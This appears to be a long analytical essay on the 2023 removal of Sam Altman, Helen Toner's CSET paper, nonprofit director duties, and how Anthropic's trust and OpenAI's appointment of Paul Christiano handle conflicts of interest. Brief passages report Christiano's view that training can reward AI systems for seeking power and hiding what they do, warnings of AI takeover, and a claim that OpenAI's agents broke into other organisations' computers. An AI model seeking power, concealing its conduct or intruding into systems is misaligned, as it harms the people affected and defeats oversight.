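The verdict for OpenAI did not settle this, because jurors could reject Musk's claims and still believe everything Toner and McCauley said about Altman. Lopatto made a similar point during McCauley's testimony, which seemed to her to have little bearing on whether anyone had made promises to Musk.

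### Did the paper cause the firing?

The simplest explanation is retaliation. Toner criticised OpenAI in print, Altman tried to remove her from the board, and she and her allies removed him first. The timing is consistent with this, since it all happened within a few weeks.

Sutskever's role does not fit an explanation centered on the paper. The other directors needed his vote to remove Altman, yet he disapproved of the paper and had at one point backed Toner's removal. He had also been thinking of removing Altman since at least the autumn of 2022, about a year before the paper came out, and the departures from the board earlier in 2023 had given him the opportunity he had been waiting for.

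Toner has an obvious interest in saying that the directors were already discussing dismissal when the quarrel began. Sutskever's testimony supports her, and he had no such interest. By 2025 he had apologised for his part in the firing and stood to gain financially if OpenAI did well.

Most of the other complaints in the table also predate the quarrel or have no connection with it. ChatGPT, for example, came out in November 2022, eleven months before the paper. The reports of Toner's testimony don't give the paper much prominence either. Summarising the testimony for The Verge, Lopatto gave Altman's lack of candour about the startup fund as the primary reason and then mentioned "some drama about Toner's paper".

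It is harder to rule out that the paper was the final factor in the decision. The directors needed all four votes, and without a new incident one of them might have hesitated for months. But the main evidence for this is the timing, and several other things happened in the same few weeks, including Sutskever's reported demotion and Murati's conversations with the board. The claim that the paper caused the firing is therefore weak, especially given the strong evidence that the directors had other reasons.

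### The quarrel as an example of dishonesty

There is much better evidence that the quarrel gave the directors another reason to distrust Altman. McCauley confirmed under oath that his alleged misstatement of her view was a factor. Toner said in 2024 that his attempt to push her out had "really damaged our ability to trust him". The episode came up again in the trial testimony about the firing.

The incident may have mattered more than its place in a list of seven suggests. The directors could check it just by asking McCauley, whereas checking a claim in Sutskever's memo would have meant questioning executives, who might have told Altman. It also resembled Murati's complaint that Altman told different people opposite things. A director who doubted the screenshots could have found them more believable after seeing what looked like the same behaviour within the board. This is an inference,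 because none of the four directors has publicly said that the incident changed their vote.

The paper mattered here only because of how Altman allegedly responded to it. If he had told all the directors that he wanted Toner to leave, he might have annoyed some of them, but he would not have given them an example of dishonesty. If he did misrepresent McCauley, the directors could have held that against him even if they thought the paper was a mistake.

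### Did the threat to Toner's seat hurry the decision?

The case for this rests on the vote count. Altman's opponents needed all four of their votes, and one of those was Toner's. They also acted as if they were in a hurry. They did not give Altman a hearing, had no permanent successor ready, and published a statement that OpenAI's own staff could not understand.

But the directors would probably have hurried even if Toner's seat had been safe, because they were keeping their discussions secret from Altman and every extra day increased the risk that he would find out. Altman won back control within five days of his removal on 17 November, which suggests they were right to worry. When Sutskever explained the rush, he blamed the board's inexperience and did not mention Toner.

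The threat to Toner's board seat could easily have added to the pressure, and at least one director probably thought about it. Nobody has produced a message or testimony showing that the directors chose the date because of it. Records of when they settled on 16 November and how close Altman then was to replacing her would help answer the question more than further argument about motives.

The directors probably did not need to remove Altman to save Toner's seat, as they have been accused of doing. Removing her probably took four of the six votes, so she, D'Angelo and McCauley could have kept her on the board by refusing to sign. Dismissing the chief executive of the world's best-known AI company was a very risky way to keep her there. Saving Toner also cannot have been Sutskever's motive if he still thought she should go, and WilmerHale's finding of good faith counts against it as the others'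 motive.

A related motive is more believable. Altman had already tried to move D'Angelo off the board, and the board was deadlocked over new members, so the independent directors may have seen the attempt to remove Toner as part of an effort to make the board easier for him to control. Altman's supporters can fairly call that a power struggle. The directors could reply that a board can't supervise a chief executive who chooses its members.

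## Was it proper for an OpenAI director to publish the paper?

Toner probably broke no legal duty by publishing the CSET paper. It appears to have relied on public information, and nobody has shown that it seriously harmed OpenAI. It is less clear whether a director should have judged her own company against its main rival at all. Her critics have a reasonable case that she should not have, based on her role as a director and how little warning her colleagues seem to have had, more than on what the paper said.

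### What a director owes a nonprofit

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), drawing lessons from the firing, says Delaware holds nonprofit directors to largely the same standards as business directors. They must inform themselves properly before making a decision (the duty of care) and put the corporation's interests ahead of their own (the duty of loyalty).

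The duty of care has little bearing on the paper, because it covers decisions that directors make for the corporation, and Toner wrote the paper in her job at CSET. The duty of loyalty applies outside the boardroom too. In *Disclosure of Confidential Information by Directors*, Scovell (2006) considered it the most likely basis for a duty of confidentiality, which would bar directors from revealing nonpublic information they learn on the board, including what their colleagues say in meetings. She found that no court or legislature had clearly imposed such a duty on nonprofit directors, but she argued that boards need one because managers will stop telling directors about problems if they expect to read about them in a newspaper.

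The duty of confidentiality in this sense doesn't require a director to agree with the organisation in public. Scovell treated criticism based on public information as opinion that the duty doesn't cover, but she warned that a public quarrel between directors can hurt an organisation even when everything they say is already public.

The paper seems to pass this test. It offers only a guess about why OpenAI had tested ChatGPT less thoroughly than GPT-4, and Toner apparently left out at least one damaging fact she knew, that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Including it would have considerably strengthened the paper's criticism of the release, but she didn't disclose it until she had left the board.

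### Does a mission change the duty?

If a director of an ordinary company publishes something that sends customers to a competitor, the shareholders lose money. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, and its directors had a duty to its charitable purpose. Losing customers therefore mattered only if it set back the goal of AI that benefits the public. A paper that helped governments recognise empty safety promises could serve this goal even if it embarrassed the company.

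Aprill and colleagues thought Toner's concern in the paper about competitors getting around their own safety reviews was part of what divided her from Altman. They defended the directors' right to question him but did not consider whether she should have raised the concern in print.

Foley & Lardner doubted that the law lets directors serve "all of humanity" to the exclusion of the company's investors and employees. This doubt seems overstated for the investors, who had signed agreements putting the mission first. But directors still could not ignore the company's fortunes. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control a charitable foundation have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, argued that giving up control of the company would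 violate this duty. The same duty would count against a director who carelessly damaged the company, because the nonprofit's interest in the company was by far its most valuable asset.

The mission therefore gave Toner more room to criticise than a director of an ordinary company would have had, but it did not make publishing part of her job as a director. As Scovell noted, a director acts for a corporation only through a proper board meeting or with the corporation's express authority. Toner had to justify the paper as a researcher who was also a director, and could not claim the deference that courts give to a board's decisions.

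### When criticism becomes disloyal

In *Shocking Technologies, Inc. v. Michael*, a Delaware judge considered how far a dissenting director may go (Noble, 2012). Simon Michael, an investor in a small start-up and a member of its board, wanted another board seat for his group of investors. The company was running out of cash and needed $3 million from Littelfuse, the only remaining potential investor. Michael encouraged Littelfuse to hold back and told it that nobody else was considering an investment. He hoped the shortage of money would force the chief executive to give in.

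Littelfuse invested anyway, and Noble awarded no damages. He still found that Michael had been disloyal by disclosing confidential information to the other side of a negotiation and risking the company's survival. Michael believed he was improving the way the company was run, but Noble did not accept that as an excuse.

Michael had also attacked the management at a stockholders' meeting. Littelfuse had been considering a further investment of perhaps $10 million to $15 million, but dropped the idea after the meeting. Noble did not treat the attack as a breach of duty, even though it may have cost the company far more than the $3 million. He saw it mainly as part of a debate among stockholders, and wrote that a board majority "may not muzzle a minority board member" merely because it dislikes what she says.

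Toner's paper looks much more like the speech at the meeting than the leak to Littelfuse. She does not appear to have disclosed any secrets, and there is no sign that she wanted to cut off OpenAI's money. The paper did not visibly frighten investors either. That autumn a venture fund was arranging to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The plan was still in place weeks after the paper came out, until Altman's firing derailed it.

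The comparison has limits, and Noble warned against reading too much into the case. Michael was speaking to fellow stockholders of Shocking Technologies, who have a recognised interest in how their company is run, while Toner was addressing policymakers and any other readers. A nonprofit has no stockholders to whom a dissenting director can appeal. Scovell thought this was a reason to let directors take confidential evidence of wrongdoing to the state attorney general, who supervises charities, but she was wary of letting them take it to the press. Toner and her co-authors, however, thought a well-made safety document had failed to convince people, which was not wrongdoing or anything an attorney general could fix.

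### Can a board tell its directors to keep quiet?

A board may be able to punish lawful criticism. Scovell described a case from 2000 in which a community college censured a board member for taking out an advertisement against a tax the college wanted voters to approve. The college had a written policy that members should "abide by and support" the board's decisions. A federal appeals court upheld the censure because it did not prevent the member from speaking.

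The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) caused an outcry when it considered a rule of this kind. In May 2006 an ACLU committee proposed that directors could disagree with a policy position but could not criticise the board or staff. Two directors had already publicly criticised the organisation's reported use of data mining on members and donors. One of them recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *How the ACLU lost its bearings* that they were threatened with suspension or removal, and that the effort ended only after a New York Times reporter asked about it.

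JURIST's *New York AG office warns ACLU not to limit board members' speech* (2006) reported that the head of New York's charities bureau would be concerned if any nonprofit restricted directors from speaking about internal policies. The ACLU (2006) announced in July that the committee had withdrawn its proposal.

Such a rule was bound to embarrass an organisation that exists to defend free speech, so the episode is weaker evidence of what an AI developer might reasonably ask of its directors. Neither dispute involved praise for a competitor. But the college had a written policy, and its board censured the member. OpenAI had announced no such conditions for Toner, and the reprimand came from Altman, whom she was supposed to supervise. He was entitled to complain as a fellow director, but he should have taken the complaint to the whole board if he wanted it to carry any authority.

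### The case against publishing

The best argument against publishing is that Toner was more likely to change what OpenAI did by using her position on the board than through a passage deep inside a think-tank paper. Most of OpenAI's critics could do little except write, but Toner could question Altman in person, ask for documents, and vote on whether he kept his job. If she thought the release of ChatGPT had undone the benefits of the GPT-4 system card, she could have said so to the people who would decide on the next release.

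Her position also affected how outsiders would read the criticism. Suppose an airline director co-writes a study concluding that a rival airline takes safety more seriously. Passengers will assume that she has seen her own airline's maintenance records. She may have used only public reports, but she cannot prove that the records contain nothing worse without revealing what is in them. OpenAI was under federal investigation, so it had good reason to dislike criticism that outsiders would assume was based on inside knowledge.

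Anthropic, the company that gained, competed directly with OpenAI for many of the same customers, researchers and investors, and it could now point to praise from an OpenAI director. Scovell cited a 1958 California case for the rule that a charity's director may not use the position to benefit another charity at the expense of her own. The rule doesn't strictly apply here, because Anthropic is a business and Toner was not using her powers as a director. But the concern behind it still applies, since people at a company should not have to wonder whether its directors are helping someone else.

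The paper may have done its most serious harm to Toner's own work as a director. She needed executives to keep her informed, and by October 2023 some directors already believed that Altman was telling them too little. The paper gave him a respectable reason to tell her even less. An executive with bad news about an unreleased model could fairly wonder whether some version of that news would appear in her next publication, however careful she had been in this one.

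Sutskever's view that publishing was "not far from obviously inappropriate" adds some weight to this case, since he was not trying to protect Altman in the autumn of 2023. His testimony is good evidence that the paper made him lose confidence in Toner, who would soon need his vote. But it is weak evidence that she did something wrong, because he gave no reason beyond finding it strange to publish the paper, and did not say that she had broken a rule or revealed a secret.

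### Was Toner biased towards Anthropic?

Just before OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever about the paper, she questioned him about Toner's link to Open Philanthropy, then about Karnofsky, and finally about the Amodeis and Anthropic. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's link to the foundation, and his lawyer objected that the questions were a waste of time.

The order of Eddy's questions implied that Toner had favoured Anthropic because of these ties, but Eddy never asked Sutskever whether Toner had done so. Eddy did ask whether Karnofsky was associated with Anthropic. Sutskever believed that he had been "at least at some point", which does not establish that he had any role there in October 2023.

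The connections are real, and one is stronger than Eddy's questions suggested. Toner had left Open Philanthropy years earlier, but it had since provided most of the money for CSET, where she still worked. A sceptic could say that the paper praised a company whose president was married to a co-founder of CSET's main funder.

None of this shows that anyone influenced the paper. Sutskever's testimony contains no evidence that Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy or Anthropic asked for the comparison or saw it before publication, or that Toner stood to gain from it. Foley & Lardner saw no sign that any director would benefit personally from Altman's removal. Toner also wrote the paper with two other people. Karnofsky had ties to OpenAI too, having sat on its board and invited Toner to take his seat. OpenAI appointed her months after the Amodeis had left to found Anthropic, so its leaders could have asked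 about all this in 2021.

A shared outlook is more plausible than a favour. Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) said Toner was seen as a leading figure in effective altruism, the movement from which Open Philanthropy also drew many of its ideas. Someone with that background might easily believe Anthropic's explanation for delaying Claude because it was what she would have hoped to hear. The paper gave Anthropic credit for a decision that few outsiders could have observed, and it was harder on OpenAI. This could reflect either a mild bias or an ordinary error of judgement.

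Toner supported a merger with Anthropic during the crisis after the firing, which confirms that she thought well of the company but does not show whether she based that opinion on evidence. Her seat on OpenAI's board could also have biased her in the other direction, by making her reluctant to criticise a company she helped govern. Anyone who objects that she was too close to Anthropic should explain why that reluctance did not cancel out any bias in Anthropic's favour.

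### The case for publishing

A study of how AI companies showed their intentions in 2023 could hardly leave out OpenAI. ChatGPT had set off the rush the paper described, and the company's system card was one of the most detailed safety documents any developer had published. Without OpenAI, the case study would mostly have covered Anthropic's good behaviour, and readers might reasonably have suspected the authors of protecting OpenAI because Toner sat on its board.

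Including OpenAI but leaving out the criticism would have been worse. If a researcher may publish only praise of a company, her praise is worthless, because she would write the same thing whatever she thought. Such praise is the cheap talk that the paper was about. Toner's criticism was believable partly because she had something to lose by making it, and it soon caused her trouble.

OpenAI could also have benefited from a director who was visibly free to criticise it. CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, told Axios in November 2023 that Altman had often cited the board's power to fire him as a reason for governments to trust the company. Murdick called this a costly signal. A board can reassure outsiders only if they think its members are independent, and a director who publicly disagrees with the chief executive is better evidence of independence than one who never does. Altman treated the paper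 only as harmful to the company, but he might have used it to show that OpenAI's unusual structure was working.

These arguments justify CSET in publishing the comparison more than they justify Toner in writing it, because Imbrie and Daniels could have made the same points about OpenAI without her. The defence of her independence also leaves out a conflict between her duty as a researcher to tell readers everything relevant she knew and her duty as a director to keep the board's secrets. She could not meet both in a case study about ChatGPT, because she knew how the board had found out about its release. She kept the secret, which was right for a director, but she was one of the few people who could have given readers a more complete account.

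### CSET's answer and the university's interest

Murdick defended the paper without addressing that problem. He described CSET as nonpartisan and evidence-based, and said the paper's authors had been "primarily looking at government entities". He said the companies offered some examples of signals that had gone well and others "where we're not sure". That is milder than the paper's judgment that OpenAI's main signal had largely failed with a wider audience.

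Axios asked whether the paper's argument about signals that only look costly was what had bothered Altman. Murdick said he knew nothing about what had happened with OpenAI's governance. The published interview, which Axios had edited for length, does not cover whether CSET had considered Toner's two roles before publishing the paper. Murdick also said he was concerned that people who wanted to maximise profit from AI "definitely have an edge now". Many people shared that view at the time, but it made CSET sound less detached from the dispute.

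University rules on outside roles would probably not have prevented the quarrel. Universities commonly ask staff to report outside posts and financial interests to check whether these might distort research. The usual concern is that researchers will go easy on companies that pay them or whose shares they own. Aprill and colleagues noted that most of the directors who removed Altman had no interest in OpenAI's for-profit entities, and the paper criticized OpenAI. If Georgetown had made such a check, it could have approved the paper without considering the harm to OpenAI that worried Altman. OpenAI needed its own rules to protect its board, because a university's rules are meant to protect its research.

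### What could Toner have done instead?

Toner had several ways to reduce the conflict in October 2023, and each would have dealt with a different part of it.

| Step | What it would have solved | What it would have left |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose her board seat prominently | Readers could allow for her interest in OpenAI | Her colleagues already knew about the seat, and she still could not tell readers what she had learned there |
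| Warn the board before publication | Colleagues could correct errors and prepare a response | A director would still be criticising OpenAI and praising its rival |
| Recuse herself from the company case study | She would no longer be judging a company she supervised | Her name would still be on the paper unless CSET published the case study separately |
| Drop the case study | OpenAI would have had little to complain about | Policymakers would lose the comparison |
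| Leave the board | She could write about OpenAI as an outsider, though still without its secrets | The board would lose an independent director |
| Leave CSET | She could concentrate on supervising OpenAI | CSET would lose a researcher, and OpenAI a director with an outside career |

Disclosure, the usual answer to a conflict of interest, does little here. It helps readers, but Altman was not complaining on their behalf. It also helps only those readers who see it, and the paper's summaries did not mention that Toner sat on OpenAI's board.

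Toner could easily have warned the board about the paper. Her reported apology suggests that she had not prepared her colleagues for it. A couple of weeks' notice would have let OpenAI point out mistakes and decide what to say if a reporter or regulator asked. But the board should not have been able to demand changes, because readers would then have had no reason to trust anything CSET wrote about OpenAI. Notice would not have made Altman like the comparison, and it might have started the quarrel a few weeks earlier. But Toner would have been in a stronger position, because nobody could have accused her of surprising the board.

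Toner's recusal from the company case study would have solved more. Imbrie and Daniels could have written it and asked someone with no ties to either company to review it. They could have stated in the paper that Toner took no part in that section. Readers would not have had to wonder what she was holding back, and OpenAI could not have said that one of its directors had ranked it below Anthropic. Some people would have ignored the statement and blamed her anyway, so publishing the case study separately, without her name, would have been better still.

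Giving up one of the roles would have been an excessive response to one passage in a paper. Scovell thought resignation was often a poor remedy for a dissenting director, because it rarely changes the decision and boards need people who disagree. She also noted that public companies must tell American regulators when a director resigns over a disagreement with the company, and suggested that nonprofits might do something similar on their tax returns. If Toner had left OpenAI quietly, outsiders might never have learned why. Her departure would also have left only two independent directors on a board of five.

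The case for choosing one role would be stronger if Toner had planned to keep writing about OpenAI and its competitors. She would then have had to recuse herself so often that her research or her board work would have suffered. OpenAI also shares some responsibility, because when it appointed her it could have asked her to give notice before writing about the company or its competitors.

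## How do later appointments of policy researchers at AI companies handle the same conflict?

AI companies have continued to recruit policy researchers for oversight roles since 2023, but there is still no standard way to handle the conflict Toner faced. Jason Matheny gave up his role at Anthropic to protect his think tank. Richard Fontaine runs a think tank and is still an Anthropic trustee. Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026 while advising the US government, and agreed to stay out of the government's work on OpenAI. OpenAI praised his independence. The day after he joined, he said publicly that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not doing enough to prevent a catastrophe, which was a much harsher judgment than anything in the CSET paper.

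### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, a month before CSET published *Decoding Intentions*. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described a body of five outsiders with no financial interest in the company, who would choose a growing share of its directors, reaching a majority within four years. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect new trustees in consultation with the company.

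| Trustee | Main outside post when appointed | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a research institute | 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 to 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of the charity Evidence Action | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 |
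| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | Since 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Since January 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Fellow at the Brookings Institution, former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since 2026 |
| Chris Stubbs | Astrophysicist at Harvard | Since October 2026 |

The last five people in the table now serve on the trust. Kahn (2026) reported the latest appointment in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Matheny and Christiano both left within eight months of the announcement, and the trust then had only three members for more than a year.

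Matheny was CSET's first director before he led RAND, and he was one of Anthropic's trustees when CSET published a paper praising the company in October 2023. He no longer worked at CSET, and there is no sign that he was involved in the paper. But his trusteeship linked CSET to Anthropic more closely than the connection OpenAI's lawyer later raised with Sutskever, which was based on Toner's former employer and a marriage.

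### How a trustee differs from a director

Anthropic's trustees choose some of the company's directors, but only the directors vote on its decisions, including who runs it. The trustees hold a special share called Class T stock, which *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described as the foundation of the arrangement. The share brings them no profits, but it lets them elect and remove certain directors. Anthropic must also notify them of some actions that could significantly change the company.

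If the trustees learned that Anthropic was about to release a model they thought was dangerous, they could not vote to stop it. They could warn the directors and, if ignored, replace the ones they had elected and hope that the new ones acted in time. They also cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out, whereas Toner could vote directly on whether Altman kept his job.

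Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected its trustees to deal mainly with long-range matters and did not expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Toner's conflict is less severe for a trustee, who doesn't have to follow every release and so depends less than she did on executives to keep passing on information. But the trustees do advise Anthropic's leaders on critical decisions, so they still learn things that readers of their research might want to know.

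The trust also has less power over the board than it appears to. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) counted seven board seats in early October. Four belonged to the trust, but one of those was vacant. Investors had elected Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi to the other three. That left three directors on each side, and under Anthropic's certificate of incorporation the chief executive breaks a tie. The trust's directors could not outvote the others until the trustees filled the fourth seat.

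Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public again changes how many directors the trust controls. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, gives the company's seven founders a joint 50.1 percent of the votes on most stockholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. The trust still formally elects a majority of the board, but according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, it can choose only three of the seven directors freely. The founders and other shareholders elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, to appoint or remove that person.

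If it takes four votes out of seven to dismiss the chief executive, the three directors whom the trust chooses freely are one short. They would have to persuade the seventh, and if the seventh refused, the trustees could not simply put in someone more willing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust altogether. (He is the newsletter writer who publishes as thezvi.)

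The trustees' own seats are safer than Toner's was, because no Anthropic executive has a vote on whether a trustee stays. Altman had a vote on whether Toner stayed and needed three more to remove her. The other trustees can presumably replace a colleague by electing someone else when a one-year term ends. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. There may be other ways to remove a trustee, but Anthropic has not published the trust agreement. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque.

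### Three think tanks, three answers

Matheny's position in 2023 was the closest to Toner's, since he worked at a policy institute while helping oversee an AI company. He resigned from the trust that December. Anthropic said he wanted to pre-empt any conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. RAND does much of its research for the American government, which was then starting to write rules for companies like Anthropic, so critics could have challenged RAND's advice on those rules while he remained a trustee. The crisis at OpenAI had ended only weeks earlier and may have made such a conflict look more urgent, but Anthropic did not mention it.

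Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, resigned as an Anthropic trustee before anyone had complained about a particular paper. His resignation removed the conflict of interest for RAND, but Anthropic lost a trustee who knew both AI policy and the intelligence services.

Fontaine still runs CNAS, a Washington think tank, while holding his position at Anthropic. When Anthropic announced his appointment in June 2025, it cited the growing overlap between AI and geopolitical risk, a subject on which CNAS also publishes. As with Toner, his conflict comes from the same knowledge that makes him useful to the company.

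Fontaine's conflict would probably show itself differently from Toner's, which became public because she criticised the company she helped govern. If a CNAS researcher recommended tighter limits on the computer chips that Chinese companies may buy, the recommendation might be sound, but it would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. Nobody at Anthropic would object, so no quarrel would alert readers to the conflict. Readers might trust the paper too much if they didn't know about Fontaine's role at Anthropic, or too little if they did.

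Recusal is also harder for the head of an institute than for one of three co-authors. Fontaine can decline to read drafts about Anthropic, but the people writing them still know they work for him. A researcher who wants a promotion may soften a criticism without being asked. CNAS could send such work to an outside editor, or print a note about Fontaine's role on every paper that concerns AI companies, but his staff would still report to him.

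Cuéllar's roles were meant to overlap only briefly. When Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment in January, he was president of the Carnegie Endowment but had already said he would leave in July for Stanford University. Anthropic disclosed this in the announcement, along with several of his other positions, including chair of the board of the Hewlett Foundation. The foundation is one of the smaller funders of CSET, which Toner now leads. This connection is weak grounds for suspicion, because the foundation's grant came years before Cuéllar joined the trust. But it illustrates how few people and funders there are in this field, and why a rule against every connection would leave hardly anyone to appoint.

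He had also helped to shape the rules for AI companies before he joined one. He and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-led a California working group on the most advanced AI models. In ChinaTalk's 2025 interview *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, Toner praised California's use of such a panel. She said the argument over an earlier bill had been "awful", but the state then convened the panel, adopted its recommendations and passed a less controversial law. Giving advice first and joining the company later is easier to defend than doing both at once, but outsiders still have to trust that an adviser was not already thinking about the next job.

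Anthropic's published safeguards for its trustees mostly concern money. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic stressed that trustees hold no shares, take no part of the profits and are paid only for their time and service. These rules are sensible, but they would not have prevented the quarrel over Toner's paper, because nobody has shown that she stood to gain financially from it. In the Cuéllar and Bernanke announcements, Anthropic set no terms for what they or their institutes could publish about the company. It did say that Bernanke would contribute to its economic research, so he will help with some of the work of a company he is meant to check.

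A simpler way to avoid Toner's problem is to appoint people who don't write about AI safety. The trust has moved in that direction since it lost Christiano, its only specialist in making AI systems safe. An economist or an astrophysicist is unlikely to publish a paper that ranks Anthropic's safety practices against OpenAI's, but may also find it harder to tell when the company's account of its own safety is wrong. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety.

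### Christiano's two jobs

OpenAI took the opposite approach and appointed a specialist. Christiano led its research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4 for its system card. He was one of the four safety experts OpenAI considered for its board in 2023.

After leaving Anthropic's trust in April 2024, he joined the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). There he evaluated advanced AI models, including for abilities that matter to national security. He was still a senior technical adviser at CAISI when the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced his appointment on 9 September 2026.

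According to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, Paul Christiano is a full director only of the foundation and attends meetings of the company's board as an observer without a vote. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported instead that he was joining both boards. He also sits on the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, under the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter. The committee oversees safety practices throughout OpenAI, and Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) described it as having the final say on new models. If that is right, he is much closer to decisions about particular releases than any of Anthropic's trustees.

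The foundation addressed Christiano's government job in a footnote, which said that as an adviser to CAISI he would recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all evaluations of models. The second recusal also covers models from Anthropic, Google and every other developer. An OpenAI director who marked a rival's model as dangerous would be in much the same position as Toner was when she compared the two companies. Christiano's recusal from all evaluations keeps him out of that position at CAISI.

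Under this arrangement, the government loses his help with evaluations, which had been a large part of his work there. The footnote also leaves unclear which matters count as OpenAI-related. If CAISI drafted a testing standard for every advanced model in the country, for example, OpenAI would have to meet it, though the standard didn't mention the company. Someone would have to decide whether that made it an OpenAI-related matter.

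Recusal also can't make him forget what he already knows. He has evaluated competitors' models for the government, and he now helps to oversee a company that would like to know how good they are. He presumably has to keep that information confidential, just as Toner had to keep OpenAI's. Her readers worried that OpenAI's secrets would leak out, whereas Anthropic or Google might worry that their own secrets will reach the company he helps to oversee.

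Some critics of his appointment were concerned about influence on the government. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) noted complaints that AI companies were hiring one senior official after another to sway regulation. Recusal helps with formal decisions, but colleagues at CAISI will still know that they have a friend on OpenAI's board.

The foundation's biography of Christiano listed his work at OpenAI, at the Alignment Research Center and in government, but left out his time as one of Anthropic's first trustees. That role was a direct tie to OpenAI's main rival, whereas Toner's ties to Anthropic were indirect. Although the role was public, had ended more than two years earlier and had given him no financial stake, a biography that included his government job should have mentioned it too.

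### Why OpenAI could live with his criticism

Christiano published a statement on X the day after his appointment. Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term" and did not think the industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

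He reasoned that AI systems may soon be able to do all the research needed to build better AI systems. Each generation would then speed up work on the next, and six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade. He also thought that the way companies train these systems can reward them for seeking power and hiding what they do. If a company built a system far more capable than people without fixing this problem, he expected humanity to lose control of it permanently and thought that most people might die.

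The severity of their criticism cannot explain why Toner and Christiano were treated differently. The CSET paper judged only that a well-made safety document had failed to reassure a wider audience, yet Altman reprimanded Toner and tried to get her off the board. The foundation welcomed Christiano as "an independent voice" and said that people who challenged prevailing assumptions made its governance stronger.

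Christiano's statement was less useful to OpenAI's competitors than the CSET paper. The paper could lead a customer to conclude that Anthropic was more careful than OpenAI and switch to it, whereas Christiano said that no AI company was safe enough, which gave customers no reason to switch. He wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's practices in particular. He also avoided seeming to praise a rival on the basis of inside knowledge, since he praised nobody and had been a director for one day.

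Timing also mattered. Christiano's fears about AI were already well known, so OpenAI could decide whether it wanted a director who held them, and a statement from someone hired for holding those views was unlikely to surprise the company. Toner's colleagues had known for two years that she wrote about AI safety, but they seem not to have expected a paper comparing their company with Anthropic.

He also wrote in his own name about the job he had just taken and why he had accepted it, so anyone reading the criticism knew his connection to OpenAI. The summaries of the CSET paper did not mention Toner's connection to the company.

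Public opinion had changed as well. In October 2023 OpenAI was a celebrated company trying to persuade regulators that it was responsible. By September 2026 its agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and the leaders of several AI companies were warning about the technology. A director who said that safeguards were inadequate was saying what many people already believed. OpenAI also stood to gain from appointing him, because it was under suspicion and a known critic on its safety committee would improve its image.

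That is a reason not to read too much into the welcome, because a company that cared little about safety could also appoint one critic to a board that can easily outvote him. A warm welcome also proves little about what happens later. Altman praised Toner's emphasis on safety when OpenAI appointed her in 2021, and they quarrelled two years later. A better test would come if Christiano said publicly that a particular OpenAI model should not have gone on sale, or that a competitor had handled the same problem better.

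Christiano has continued to speak out, though not in that way. In November 2026, Mowshowitz quoted him in *AI #194* warning of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", and reported in *AI #195* that he had repeated the warning on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Because Christiano is a director of OpenAI, listeners may well wonder whether he has seen something in an unreleased model. Mowshowitz presented the warning as a response to a new public report by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. But Christiano cannot easily prove that his view rests only on that report, any more than Toner could have proved that she was using only public information.

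No complaint from OpenAI's leaders about any of this has become public, but that is weak evidence that they are content. Altman's complaint about Toner was also private, and reporters obtained his email only after the board had fired him.

It is also unclear how secure Christiano's seat is. The foundation did not say in its announcement who could remove him. Under the 2016 bylaws, a majority of the other directors could have done so without giving a reason, and Altman rejoined the board in 2024. If that rule still applies, Christiano has much the same legal protection as Toner had. His real protection would be that OpenAI would embarrass itself by dismissing a man it had just praised for independence, which is a modest example of a company tying its own hands.

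### Did anyone write better rules?

OpenAI announced in March 2024, along with the results of the WilmerHale review, that it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and adopted new guidelines for its board. It didn't say what had changed in the policy, so outsiders can't tell whether a director who wanted to publish something like the CSET paper today would have to warn the board or get its permission first.

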